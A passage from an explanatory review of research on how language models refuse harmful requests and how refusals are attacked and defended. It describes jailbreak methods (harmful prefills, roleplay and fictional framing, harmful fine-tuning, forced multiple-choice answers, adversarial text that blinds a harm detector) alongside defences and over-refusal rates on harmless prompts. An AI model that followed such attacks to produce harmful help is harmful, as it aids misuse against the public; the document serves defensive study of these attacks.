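Training has to connect the representation of harm to a refusal, and it appears to do so mainly at the very start of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. They gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

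They then tested the effect of those words on base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no safety training. The researchers placed a refusal prefix at the start of the reply, let the model write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge whether the result was harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies.

| Prefix supplied | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat | Gemma base | Gemma chat |
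|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 0 | 85.4 | 2.1 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Two other prefixes left the Llama base model at 16.4% and 5.4%, and the Gemma base model at 8.7% and 2.7%. A few words removed most of the harm from models that had never learned to refuse. This is because, in the text that a base model learns from, writers who begin a sentence with "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they were asked. "I apologize" alone works less well because it commits the writer to much less.

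With the longest refusal prefix, a base model is nearly as safe as a chat model, though Qi and colleagues say the two are equally safe. Llama still gave about 7 harmful replies out of 330 with that prefix, because the model wrote the rest of each reply itself. A fixed refusal would have prevented this.

If a few opening words are enough, safety training can succeed by making those words likely and changing little else. To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the chat model's next-token probabilities with the base model's at each position k in a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

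D_k = Σ_i p_chat(i) × log(p_chat(i) / p_base(i))

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and both probabilities are conditional on the request and the answer up to position k. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the chat model gives a refusal token 95% at the first position while the base model gives it 5%. The divergence there is about 2.65. Ten words into the answer, the chat model might give the next word 60% and the base model 50%, for a divergence of about 0.02. In the measured curves, the two models likewise differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

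Ordinary training methods do little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful reply. The written examples it learns to imitate almost never begin to help with a crime and then stop. When it learns from scores on its own replies, a model that already opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful beginning, so there is little harmful text later in its replies to penalise.

Shallow alignment explains several weaknesses. If someone supplies the beginning of a harmful answer as a prefill, the chat models' rate of harmful continuations rises from near zero to over 50% as the prefill gets longer. Randomly sampling many replies can also produce one that doesn't start with a refusal. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the first tokens most, and it raised Llama 2's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

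As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained models on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which often made the models more robust to such attacks. Llama 2 and Gemma are now old and small, and a provider's model trained this way could recover from a harmful beginning much more often than the 2024 figures suggest.

### What survives a prefill

A prefill gets past the refusal without changing the request. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examined what happens to the representation of harm when a prefill does this. The main experiments used a short affirmative prefill on four open chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 100% to 3% in Qwen2.5 1.5B, and from 63% to 0% in the weakest of the four. Larger models resisted the prefill slightly better. Their refusal rates fell from 98% to 24% at 7 billion parameters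 and from 100% to 15% at 14 billion.

Kwon fitted a linear probe to the activations at the last token of the prompt. In the 1.5B model, the harmful prompts that the model answered under the attack averaged a score of 0.975, while harmless prompts averaged 0.055. As Kwon points out, the prefill could not have changed these scores, because the model computes those activations before it reaches the prefill and later tokens cannot change them. The experiment could still have shown that the model represented harm only weakly in the prompts it answered, but their scores were high.

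The harm signal is related to whether the model refuses. With a weaker prefill, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts and answered the other 29, and the probe's score predicted which ones it refused, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72. A strong prefill seems to outweigh the signal.

To find where in the reply this happens, Kwon added the harm direction back into the activations at different positions within a short window, made up of the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding it over the first half of the window brought refusals back to 42%, and adding it over the whole window brought them to 41%. Refusals reached only 6% when it was added over the second half, and 9% when it was added at the first token of the reply alone. In these models, the decision point is therefore more like a span of several tokens than a single instant, and the reply is largely settled after that.

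A more complete intervention worked better. Kwon measured the difference in the model's early activations between replies that refuse and replies that comply, then added that difference during the attack. This restored refusals on 74% of prompts not used in the measurement, whereas a random change of the same size restored none.

Kwon tested whether the prefill actively suppresses a safety mechanism or the model just continues the text it has, by cutting the attention from the early part of the reply to the prefill. Attention is how a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. The cut raised refusals from 3% to 24% in the chat model. In the base model, which has no safety training to suppress, the same cut reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while cutting an equal amount of attention to other tokens changed nothing. Most of the prefill's effect therefore seems to come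 from the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began. Qi and colleagues' base models probably gave safe replies after "I cannot" for the same reason.

The probe in this study also makes a tempting guardrail. It flagged 100% of the harmful prompts under attack and none of the harmless ones. Kwon attaches several conditions to that result:

- The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions and easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. On XSTest's harmless but alarming questions, the probe fired 12% of the time.
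- The probe had learned the phrasing of one collection. It gave harmful prompts from that collection an average score of 0.97 and XSTest's unsafe prompts only 0.49. Training on a second source raised the false positive rate on XSTest's harmless questions to 64%.
- The immunity covers only attacks on the response side, which leave the prompt alone. A jailbreak that rewrites the prompt also changes the activations that the probe reads.

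Any classifier that checks prompts is equally immune to prefills, as Kwon acknowledges, so this immunity supports the trigger's placement more than the particular trigger. The study is also one researcher's work on small models. Most of its refusal counts come from matching stock phrases, and its finding that refusals return after attention is cut did not clearly replicate on a 7B chat model.

### Native refusals that read like templates

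Qi and colleagues found that refusals begin with a narrow set of openings, so native refusals can be as repetitive as those an operator writes in advance. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. GPT-4o refused 144 times without giving a reason, and 72% of those refusals were identical. Llama 3.1 8B did so 141 times, with refusals built around one short sentence.

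*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Llama 3 8B. Half of the model's replies to 1,000 harmful instructions opened with "I cannot provide information". For harmless instructions, the most common five-word opening appeared in only about 1% of replies. Training alone can produce this much repetition, without a filter.

You also can't tell much from the wording of a refusal about how reliably the model will refuse. GPT-4o repeatedly refused with nearly the same sentence, but it complied fully or partly with about a fifth of the prompts in Li and colleagues' set.

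Newer models' refusals vary more and usually include a reason. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. Apologies appeared in over 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in between 0% and 4% by early 2026. Li and colleagues did not test how users react to these styles. They used a language model to label most of the replies, though its labels agreed well with those of human coders on the main categories.

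### Training on the refusal or on the reason

The wording of the refusals a model is trained on also affects which requests it refuses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split safety-training replies into a statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the safety replies. The table shows the percentage of requests that two of the fine-tuned models answered. Low percentages are better on AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, which contain harmful requests, and high percentages are better on XSTest and OKTest, which contain harmless requests that sound harmful.

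| | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, statement only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rationale only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Mistral 7B, statement only | 5 | 1 | 56 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B, rationale only | 4 | 6 | 75 | 77 |
| Mistral 7B, both | 1 | 0 | 49 | 55 |

Models that learned only the rationale answered many more of the harmless requests. Asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on both parts apologised and declined, while the one trained only on rationales explained how to do it. The rationale-only models were slightly less safe. Both answered 6% of the MaliciousInstruct requests, while the other models answered 2% or less. Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable, which is fair for AdvBench but slightly overstates the rationale-only models' safety on MaliciousInstruct.

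Moving the statement from the beginning of the training replies to the end also raised the share of XSTest prompts the Llama model answered, from 39% to 60%. This fits the account of shallow alignment. A model that has to choose a stock opening right after the prompt can learn to choose it based on alarming words, but a model that has to write a reason needs to represent what the request is about. Rationales that named the requested action raised the share of XSTest prompts answered to 80%, though the share of harmful requests answered also rose slightly.

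In these tests, a model without a stock refusal was no easier to jailbreak. Across four collections of adversarial prompts, the Llama model answered an average of 20% after training on rationales alone, 21% after training on both rationales and refusal statements, and 25% after training on refusal statements alone. The figures come from small models trained on very little safety data, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a commercial model.

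### How native refusals hold up under later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model, and even harmless training data can weaken its refusals. Zhang and colleagues suspected that template refusals are especially fragile because they have so little to do with the request. In one test, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, within roughly 100 training steps. Learning either one also required far larger changes to the model's output weights than learning natural refusals did. On this view, a model trained on a template learns to output a fixed string, which further training can easily overwrite.

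They compared training on templates with training on natural refusals, which explain the harm in the particular request, and then continued training on ordinary data. The percentages of harmful replies before and after this second stage were as follows:

| | Templates, before | Templates, after | Natural, before | Natural, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3 | 74.8 | 28.8 | 58.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9 | 86.5 | 10.5 | 70.1 |

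Qwen and Mistral both ended up safer with natural refusals than with templates, but more than half of the replies were still harmful. Much of the advantage existed before the second stage began. During that stage, the harmful share of Qwen's replies rose slightly more with natural refusals (30 points) than with templates (26 points). For Mistral, it rose by 60 points with natural refusals and 63 with templates. The evidence that natural refusals last longer was clearer in a third model, where the rises were 26 points with natural refusals and 38 with templates.

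An operator who fine-tunes a model therefore has to test its refusals again, whatever their style. Fine-tuning doesn't weaken a fixed refusal outside the model, although a trigger that reads the model's activations may need refitting when the weights change.

### When the format leaves no room to refuse

Everything so far assumes that the model may write a sentence, but many applications restrict its answer to something shorter, such as a category label or a single letter. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, studied this restriction with a public test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B each question both with four lettered options and as an open question.

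The models refused a substantial share of the questions when asked them in open-ended form. When the same questions came with lettered options, the models almost never refused, even on the ones Llama declined in most of its ten open-ended attempts, and they answered those correctly about as often as the rest. The two measurements differ somewhat, because the researchers looked for refusal phrases in up to 256 tokens of open-ended text but read only the most probable next token in the lettered form. Still, a user who gave the model lettered options would have received an answer.

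The activations suggest how this happens. In Llama, the probability of a refusal token builds gradually from about the eleventh layer when the question is open. With lettered options, the model settles on a letter between layers 15 and 18, and the probability of a refusal token stays near zero throughout. The activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that Llama usually refused, under 0.04 for the same questions with options, and about 0.03 for harmless prompts. A trigger that reads the refusal direction might therefore fail to fire in the same cases where the format has already kept the model from refusing on its own.

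Epifantsev and colleagues then disabled the parts of Llama's attention that contribute most to choosing a letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a refusal token rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen parts had almost no effect, so selecting a letter appears to compete with refusing. This competition is only part of the explanation, since a refusal remained unlikely after the change, and the effect was weaker in Qwen. The instruction to answer with a letter was enough to trigger the effect, wherever in the prompt it appeared.

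These results make multiple-choice tests weaker evidence of safety. Such a test can show that a model has dangerous knowledge, but very little about whether the model would refuse to share it in conversation. In an application that accepts only labels, the model may have no acceptable way to refuse, but a trigger that runs on the prompt can still stop the request before the model has to choose a label.

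### Anthropic withdraws prefill

Prefill used to be an ordinary developer feature. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic offered it to make Claude easier to direct, and that attackers could exploit it. In documentation from July 2025, Anthropic still explained that if the last message in a request was the assistant's, the reply would continue from it. A developer could use this to start a reply in a particular format.

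Anthropic's newer models reject such requests. A user's June 2026 post, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, reproduces the error message: the model doesn't support prefill, and "The conversation must end with a user message." The software company Agno reports the same change for Claude 4.6 and later models in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Its software now adds a user message whenever a conversation would otherwise end with an assistant message.

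Anthropic has restricted other ways of fixing part of the model's turn in advance. Developers could previously require a model to call a tool (an outside function such as a search) instead of replying in text. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 return an error when a request requires a tool call, though developers can still leave the choice to the model or forbid tools altogether. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also check the earlier part of a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. A request fails if a developer edits the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back model reasoning that came after the edited part of the conversation.

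Anthropic's removal of prefill blocks the most direct way to carry out the attack that Kwon studied, at least through its own interface. People who run an open model on their own computers can still start the reply however they like, because they control the whole token sequence. The removal also prevents operators from using prefill defensively. They can no longer start a recent Claude model's reply with "I cannot" and let the model finish the refusal in its own words, so an operator who wants to be sure of the opening has to supply the entire refusal.

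## Steering the model toward refusal while it writes the words

An operator who controls the token sequence can leave some or all of a refusal for the model to write. The operator can write only the opening, make such an opening more likely, make the model begin a new turn partway through its reply, or change the model's activations and let it write every word. The more the model writes, the better the refusal can fit the request, but the less certain it is that the user will get one. With all of these methods, the model may still comply with the request after a refusal opening.

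### Supplying the first words

A prefill can start a refusal as easily as it can start a harmful answer. The software places words such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot" directly after the assistant header, and the model finishes the sentence. Qi and colleagues showed how strongly this kind of opening affects even base models. But an operator who used it on every prompt would turn away nearly every user, so the operator still needs a way to separate harmful prompts from the rest.

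Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prefix Guidance*, use the forced refusal itself for this. A model that has to complete an apology usually gives a reason, and the reason depends on the prompt. After a harmful prompt, the open model Vicuna called the request unethical and illegal. After a harmless one about picking three fitness topics from a list, it wrote that the list was incomplete, which the researchers class as a hallucination. Their defence has three steps:

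1. The software forces the opening and lets the model write 50 more tokens.
2. A small separate classifier reads those tokens and decides whether the reason concerns harm.
3. If it does, the model finishes the refusal. If it doesn't, the software discards the text and runs the original prompt again without the forced opening.

A user with a harmless prompt loses only a little time, about a second if the model writes 50 tokens a second. But the classifier, like any other trigger, can make mistakes. If it mislabels a reason as unrelated to harm, the software reruns the original prompt, including any jailbreak in it, and the user receives the native continuation. The user receives a refusal with a possibly invented reason if the classifier mislabels that reason as related to harm.

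The best opening varied between models. The researchers tried openings of different lengths on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts and kept the one that produced the fewest misleading reasons. For Vicuna it was "I'm sorry, but I cannot". For another open model, Guanaco, it was a longer phrase that ended in "encourage anyone to". For Llama 2 it was the single word "I". A helpful answer can also begin with "I", so Llama 2's own safety training presumably led it to continue with a refusal.

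They tested the method on these three models, each with 7 billion parameters, against five kinds of jailbreak, and reported that it protected better on average than the defences they compared it with. The models are now old, and a current model may give different reasons after a forced apology, so an operator would have to choose the opening again and retrain the classifier.

### Raising the odds of a refusal

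An operator can also leave the choice of opening to the model and only shift the probabilities. Before the softmax, the software adds a bias b to the logit of a token that opens a refusal. If the token's original probability is p, the new one is:

p′ = p × e^b / (p × e^b + 1 − p)

Suppose the model has a 20% chance of refusing a harmful request and the operator adds 3 to the refusal logit. The odds of a refusal rise from 0.25 to about 5, which is a probability of about 83.4%. That is a large improvement for a single attempt, but a user can ask again. If the software samples ten replies independently, the chance that they all open with a refusal is 0.834¹⁰, or about 16%, so the chance that at least one doesn't is about 84%.

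Cutting that 84% to 1% would take a larger bias, about 8.3, so that each attempt opens with a refusal about 99.9% of the time. But the same bias would raise the chance of refusing a harmless request from 1% to about 98%. A bias strong enough to stop a persistent user therefore needs a trigger to turn it on, just as a fixed refusal does.

The example also assumes that one token stands for refusal, which is rarely true of an ordinary chat model. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) examined the replies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, to 11,000 prompts and found that "I can't" accounted for about 88% of its refusals. That phrase is three tokens long and has two versions, one for each form of apostrophe. A bias on the first token alone would favour "I'd be happy to help" as much as "I can't". The phrase's probability is also not a very good trigger, because it separated refused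 prompts from answered ones with an AUROC of only 0.764.

Developers can avoid this problem by giving the model a token that has no other use. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on replies that each began with one of two new tokens, "refuse" for refusals and "respond" for all other replies. The training data included about 10,000 refusals of requests that were unsafe, incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities.

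When the model is in use, the software reads the probability of the refuse token and inserts the token if that probability exceeds a threshold T. If a prompt gives the token a probability of 0.2, the software always inserts it when T is 0.1 and never when T is 0.5. Repeating the question therefore can't change whether the token appears, as it could with a biased random draw. The operator can change the refusal rate by moving T, without retraining the model. If each kind of refusal has its own token, the operator can also suppress one kind and leave the others in place.

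An operator might want a low threshold even on harmless questions. In one of their examples, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. With a high threshold, the model begins with the respond token and gives the year as 1952, while with a low one it begins with the refuse token and explains that H.G. Wells wrote the book. The training data included corrections of false premises as a kind of refusal, and here the correction is the more useful reply.

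After the refuse token, the model still generates its own reply. Jain and colleagues note that the link between the token and an actual refusal isn't guaranteed, so they had another language model judge the full replies instead of counting tokens. Their method also requires fine-tuning, so an operator who only rents access to a finished model can't use it.

### Making the model begin its turn again

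A forced opening does nothing about a reply that turns harmful later. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, describe a defence developed at ByteDance that repeats the start of the model's turn while the reply is under way. They call the basic version "rethinking". It works like this:

1. About every 100 tokens, the software forks the stream, which means that it makes a second copy of the conversation, including the unfinished reply. It reuses the computation already stored for that text, so the model doesn't have to process it again.
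2. The software adds the assistant header to the end of the copy, as though the model's turn were about to begin.
3. The model writes up to 20 tokens from that point.
4. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software returns it to the user and stops the original reply. Otherwise it deletes the copy, and the original reply continues.

The header gives the model a new point at which to decide whether to refuse, in the position where shallow alignment makes a refusal most likely. By then the model has also written part of the answer, which often shows more clearly than the prompt whether the exchange is harmful. The researchers compared activations from harmful and harmless conversations at several depths. The two groups overlapped at the start of the reply. They separated more cleanly the further into the reply the header was inserted, but became harder to tell apart at the last ordinary token.

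A 20-token lookahead after every 100 tokens adds at most a fifth to the text the model generates. The gaps between checks matter more to safety, because an application that displays words as they appear could show up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the first check. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a few harmful tokens may get out, and in some of their tests they checked every 25 tokens instead.

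They also built a version without the lookahead. The software still inserts the header, but a linear probe reads the activations there, and the reply is stopped if the probe fires. The researchers trained the probe on samples taken every 25 tokens from about 30,000 conversations, and it classified more than 99.5% of the validation samples correctly. Since the model writes no part of the refusal, this version is a trigger for an override, and it uses the header only to get a clearer reading.

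In the main test, the researchers started the model's turn with 500 tokens of a harmful answer written by a GPT model they had fine-tuned to comply. The first two columns of the table show the percentage of these cases that Google's Gemma 2 9B refused, or that the added defence caught, on two collections of harmful requests. The other columns show the over-refusal percentage on programming tasks (HumanEval), general exam questions (MMLU), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and XSTest.

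| | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | HumanEval | MMLU | GPQA | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B alone | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 14.0 |
| Deep alignment | 58.1 | 47.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 12.8 |
| Self-Defense | 99.2 | 95.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 20.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 94.6 | 93.0 | 6.7 | 13.2 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 99.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| Any-Depth, rethinking | 90.8 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
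| Any-Depth, probe | 100.0 | 99.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Deep alignment, from Qi and colleagues, trains the model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. In Self-Defense, the model judges whether its own reply was harmful. Granite Guardian is a separate classifier from IBM, similar to Llama Guard. No method had an over-refusal rate above 1.8% on four further sets of harmless mathematics, reasoning and factual questions.

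Inserting the header recovered most of the refusals that the prefill had removed, and the probe recovered nearly all of them. Llama Guard 4 did well on XSTest's alarming but harmless questions, yet flagged about one in eight ordinary exam questions, so a single benchmark is not a reliable measure of over-refusal.

For Gemma alone, the over-refusal columns show the model's own refusals, but for Any-Depth Alignment and the separate classifiers, they show only the replies that a check flagged. Gemma would still refuse 14.0% of the XSTest questions itself, so users would see a total refusal rate of 14.0% to 20.2% with rethinking and 14.0% to 14.4% with the probe, depending on how many of the flagged replies were already refusals.

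Five hundred tokens of openly harmful text also give a detector a lot of evidence. Tests with jailbreak prompts, where the model wrote the whole reply, are closer to ordinary misuse. Across four such attacks, the probe cut the average attack success rate on Gemma from over 50% to 2%. The researchers counted a defence as successful if any check fired, so these figures leave out any text the model wrote before that check.

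How well rethinking works depends on how readily the model already refuses. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused in fewer than 25% of cases after a 100-token prefill, and re-inserting the header raised that to over 95%, even after a 500-token prefill. Rethinking did noticeably worse on a DeepSeek reasoning model with weaker safety training. The probe stayed near 100% on that model, so the signal was present in the activations, but the model often didn't turn it into a refusal.

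The probe also held up better than safety training when the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on harmless instructions. With a 100-token prefill, 50 steps of fine-tuning cut the deeply aligned model's refusal rate from 90% to 10%. The probe still caught more than 99% of cases after 1,000 steps.

Developers can also train a model to restart its own reply, an approach known as backtracking. The model learns to output a special reset token when its text has become harmful. The software then discards the text so far, and the model begins a new reply. Backtracking requires no scheduled checks, but it works only if the model produces the token, whereas Any-Depth Alignment inserts the header on schedule, whatever the model has written.

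### Adding a refusal direction under a condition

Changing the activations leaves every word to the model. Arditi and colleagues added their refusal direction without checking the prompt first. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) makes the addition conditional. It introduces a second direction, the condition vector c, which researchers compute by contrasting activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The software compares c with the prompt's activation h and steers only if the two are similar enough:

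x′ = x + αv if cos(h, c) > θ, and otherwise x′ = x

Here x is the activation to change, v is the refusal direction, α is the strength and θ is the threshold. The operator can reverse the comparison, for example to build a cooking assistant that refuses everything except questions about food. The operator can also use several conditions at once. None of this requires fine-tuning the model.

According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which reimplemented the method, the check runs only once, while the model processes the prompt, and the search for the best layer covers only the first 15 layers. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) points out that if the condition is met, steering stays on for the entire reply, and otherwise the model isn't steered at all. With a strict threshold, raising the strength hardly helps, because most of the prompts that need steering never receive it.

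A poorly placed threshold can do just as much damage by making a model refuse harmless prompts. *AlphaSteer* (2025) tested the method on two sets of math problems and measured 0% accuracy on every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the math problems had condition values on the same side of the threshold as harmful prompts, so the model refused to solve them. *AlphaSteer* proposes a competing method, and a better-chosen condition might have avoided the failure. A fixed refusal attached to the same condition would have blocked the same problems.

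The strength α needs as much care as the condition. *PatchBench* (2026), which still uses conditional steering as a baseline, chooses the value that produces the most refusals without degrading the text too much. *J-Anchor* (2026) instead adjusts the strength during the reply. It records the model's harm and refusal signals before a prefill begins, then adds back only as much of the refusal signal as the prefill and later text have removed. It reports that the refusal signal fades much faster than the harm signal during a prefill, which agrees with Kwon's finding that the representation of harm survives. On four models, the method substantially reduced attack success with little change in behaviour on harmless prompts.

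### Steering and a fixed refusal behind one detector

Steering and fixed refusals are hard to compare when they have different triggers. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, used the same detector to trigger both. They worked mainly with Falcon-Mamba 7B, an open model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. On their main question, they conclude that such models share the refusal direction found in ordinary chat models.

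A linear probe scores the prompt once. If it fires, the software steers at eight layers for every token of the reply:

y′ = y + αû

In this formula, y is a layer's output, û is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and α is the strength, which they set to 4. They tested three classes of jailbreak with 200 harmful prompts each. Prefix injection pushes the model toward a compliant opening, persona roleplay assigns it a character, and fictional framing presents the request as part of a story. The table gives attack success and over-refusal rates in percent.

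| | Prefix injection | Persona roleplay | Fictional framing | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.0 | 81.5 | 87.0 | 12.0 |
| Steering on every prompt | 5.0 | 30.0 | 16.5 | 86.0 |
| Steering when the detector fires | 5.0 | 30.0 | 16.5 | 12.0 |
| Conditional activation steering | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 12.0 |

Steering worked equally well against the attacks with and without the detector. The detector reduced refusals of harmless prompts; without it, the model refused 86.0% of them. Llama Guard 3 judged the replies, and it agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of the replies used to check it. Its only errors were labelling safe replies as harmful, so the results may slightly understate how well the defence works.

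The unchanged over-refusal rate of 12.0% looks better than it is, because Bosco and Srinivasan had trained the detector not to fire on prompts of that kind. On OR-Bench-hard, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the detector fired on 21%. The unprotected model refused 32.5% of these prompts. Giving a fixed refusal after each detection raised the total to 47.5%, and steering raised it to 46.3%. Both responses cut attack success from 100% to 0% in the same comparison, so Bosco and Srinivasan write that steering only matches detect-then-refuse and adds no protection of its own.

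If the model's own refusals and the detector's false alarms had never overlapped, the fixed refusal would have produced a total refusal rate of 53.5%. The actual total was 6 points lower, so about 6% of the prompts were false alarms that the model would have refused anyway. Another 15% were false alarms that it would have answered. The steered model refused 94% of all the false alarms. The rest make up about 1.3% of all the prompts, which is close to the observed gap of 1.2 points between the fixed refusal and steering. Letting the model write the words therefore avoided a refusal on about one harmless prompt in 80.

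Steering made almost no difference to the two rates that operators usually measure. It might still produce more informative refusals, because the model can refer to the request.

### Missed detections and failed steering

An attack can get past gated steering because the detector misses it, or because the detector flags it and the model complies anyway. A fixed refusal behind the same detector prevents only the second kind of failure, so an operator choosing between steering and a fixed refusal needs to know which kind is more common.

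In the roleplay test, nearly all the failures seem to have come from the model rather than the detector. The detector fired on every disguised harmful prompt in a separate check, and steering every prompt left attack success at the same 30.0%. Without steering, 13 of the 200 replies opened with a refusal or disclaimer. With steering, 169 did, but 28 of the steered replies clearly returned to the assigned character and began to help. A fixed refusal would have ended all of these replies before the model wrote any harmful text.

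The researchers reduced the 30.0% to 17.5% by also suppressing the direction that the assigned character adds to the activations. This didn't work on two models with other architectures. On the ordinary chat model Mistral 7B, adding the refusal direction alone raised attack success on roleplay from 63.5% to 78.0%, even though the detector flagged the harmful prompts.

On RWKV-6, another model without attention, the detector caught all the harmful prompts in plain form but none of them inside a roleplay attack. The replies to the roleplay prompts were therefore identical with and without the defence. A fixed refusal would not have helped either, because the software would have sent it only if the detector had fired.

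The detector can also fail when an attacker targets it directly. On Falcon-Mamba, the researchers searched for text that would lower the detector's score when added to a harmful prompt. With this text added, the share of prompts the detector fired on fell from 100% to 0%, and attack success rose from 6.7% to 95.0%. This detector averaged over the whole prompt, a weakness that Kramár and colleagues had found with long prompts. A version that gave more weight to the highest-scoring tokens fired on all of these prompts.

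An experiment on Mistral shows that an attacker can exploit the same weakness. The researchers let an automated attack adapt to the steered model. The attack succeeded 2.3% of the time when steering was always on and 15.3% of the time when steering depended on the detector. Against detector-dependent steering, an attack that hadn't adapted succeeded 3.7% of the time. Most of the attacker's gain therefore came from preventing the detector from triggering.

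### When steering breaks the text

Conditional activation steering has a misleading attack success rate of 100% in the Falcon-Mamba table, higher than with no defence. The detector triggered the steering, but the steering disrupted the model so much that it produced repetitive text. Only 9.5% of its replies to harmful prompts were coherent. The judge scored the broken text as harmful because it wasn't a refusal, although a user would have learned little or nothing from it.

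Bosco and Srinivasan traced the problem to how the refusal direction was estimated. Each layer of the model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Their version of conditional steering computed the direction from the residual stream, while their own method computed it from a single layer's output. To test whether it also mattered where the direction was added, they added the direction from their own method to the residual stream. Attack success was 6.0%, the same as when they added it in the usual place. With the direction computed from the residual stream, attack success was 100%.

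This doesn't show that conditional steering fails in general. At a lower strength, the success rate of prefix injection attacks fell to 41.0%. The researchers also found that directions from the running total worked on some models within a narrow range of low strengths. Arditi and colleagues took their successful direction from the running total too.

Even a well-estimated direction works only within a limited range of strengths. On Mistral, where prefix injection succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, Bosco and Srinivasan measured the following:

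| Strength | Attack success (%) | Coherent replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 88 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 39 | 100 |
| 2.0 | 15 | 100 |
| 3.0 | 78 | 89 |
| 4.0 | 87 | 40 |

A steering strength of 2 gave good protection, while 1 did almost nothing and 3 undid most of the benefit. The best strength also differed between models, so an operator has to find it for each one, which a fixed refusal doesn't require.

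A more serious problem is that the protection weakened in longer replies. All the main results come from replies of at most 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. When the researchers let Falcon-Mamba write 256 tokens at the same strength, attack success rose from 5.0% to 17.5% for prefix injection and from 30.0% to 55.0% for roleplay. Most of the longer replies were also incoherent, with only 10.5% and 23.5% passing the coherence test. At that length, the lower strengths they tried kept the text readable but gave no protection, and a higher one made all of it incoherent.

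Real answers often run to several hundred tokens, so this finding counts heavily against constant steering, at least on this model. The detector classifies the prompt before the reply begins, so a fixed refusal is just as reliable when the answer would have been long.

### Correcting only the replies that look wrong

Gated steering and detect-then-refuse can only add refusals. If the model wrongly refuses the student who asks about bombing a test, neither can restore the answer. *RISA* (2026) describes a design that corrects both wrongful and missed refusals. The model first writes its normal reply, and the software records whether it is a refusal. A separate verifier then gives the prompt a score between 0 and 1, or returns no verdict.

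The software uses two thresholds on this score to decide whether to keep the reply, have the model write a new one or enforce a refusal. It steps in only when strong evidence from the verifier conflicts with what the model did. For example, it would enforce a refusal if the model had agreed to help with an attack on a school and the verifier rated the prompt as clearly harmful, and it would have the model try again if the model had refused the student's question and the verifier rated it as clearly harmless.

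When the verifier's result is uncertain, the user gets the model's own reply. This protects harmless users from refusals based on weak evidence, but it also lets a harmful answer through whenever the evidence against it is weak. As with any check on a finished reply, the application has to hold the text back until the check is complete.

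## What each intervention can guarantee

Behind the same detector, steering and a fixed refusal can have almost identical error rates, as Bosco and Srinivasan found. An operator can still promise more about a fixed refusal. A measured error rate describes the prompts in one test, whereas the following statement depends only on how the software works:

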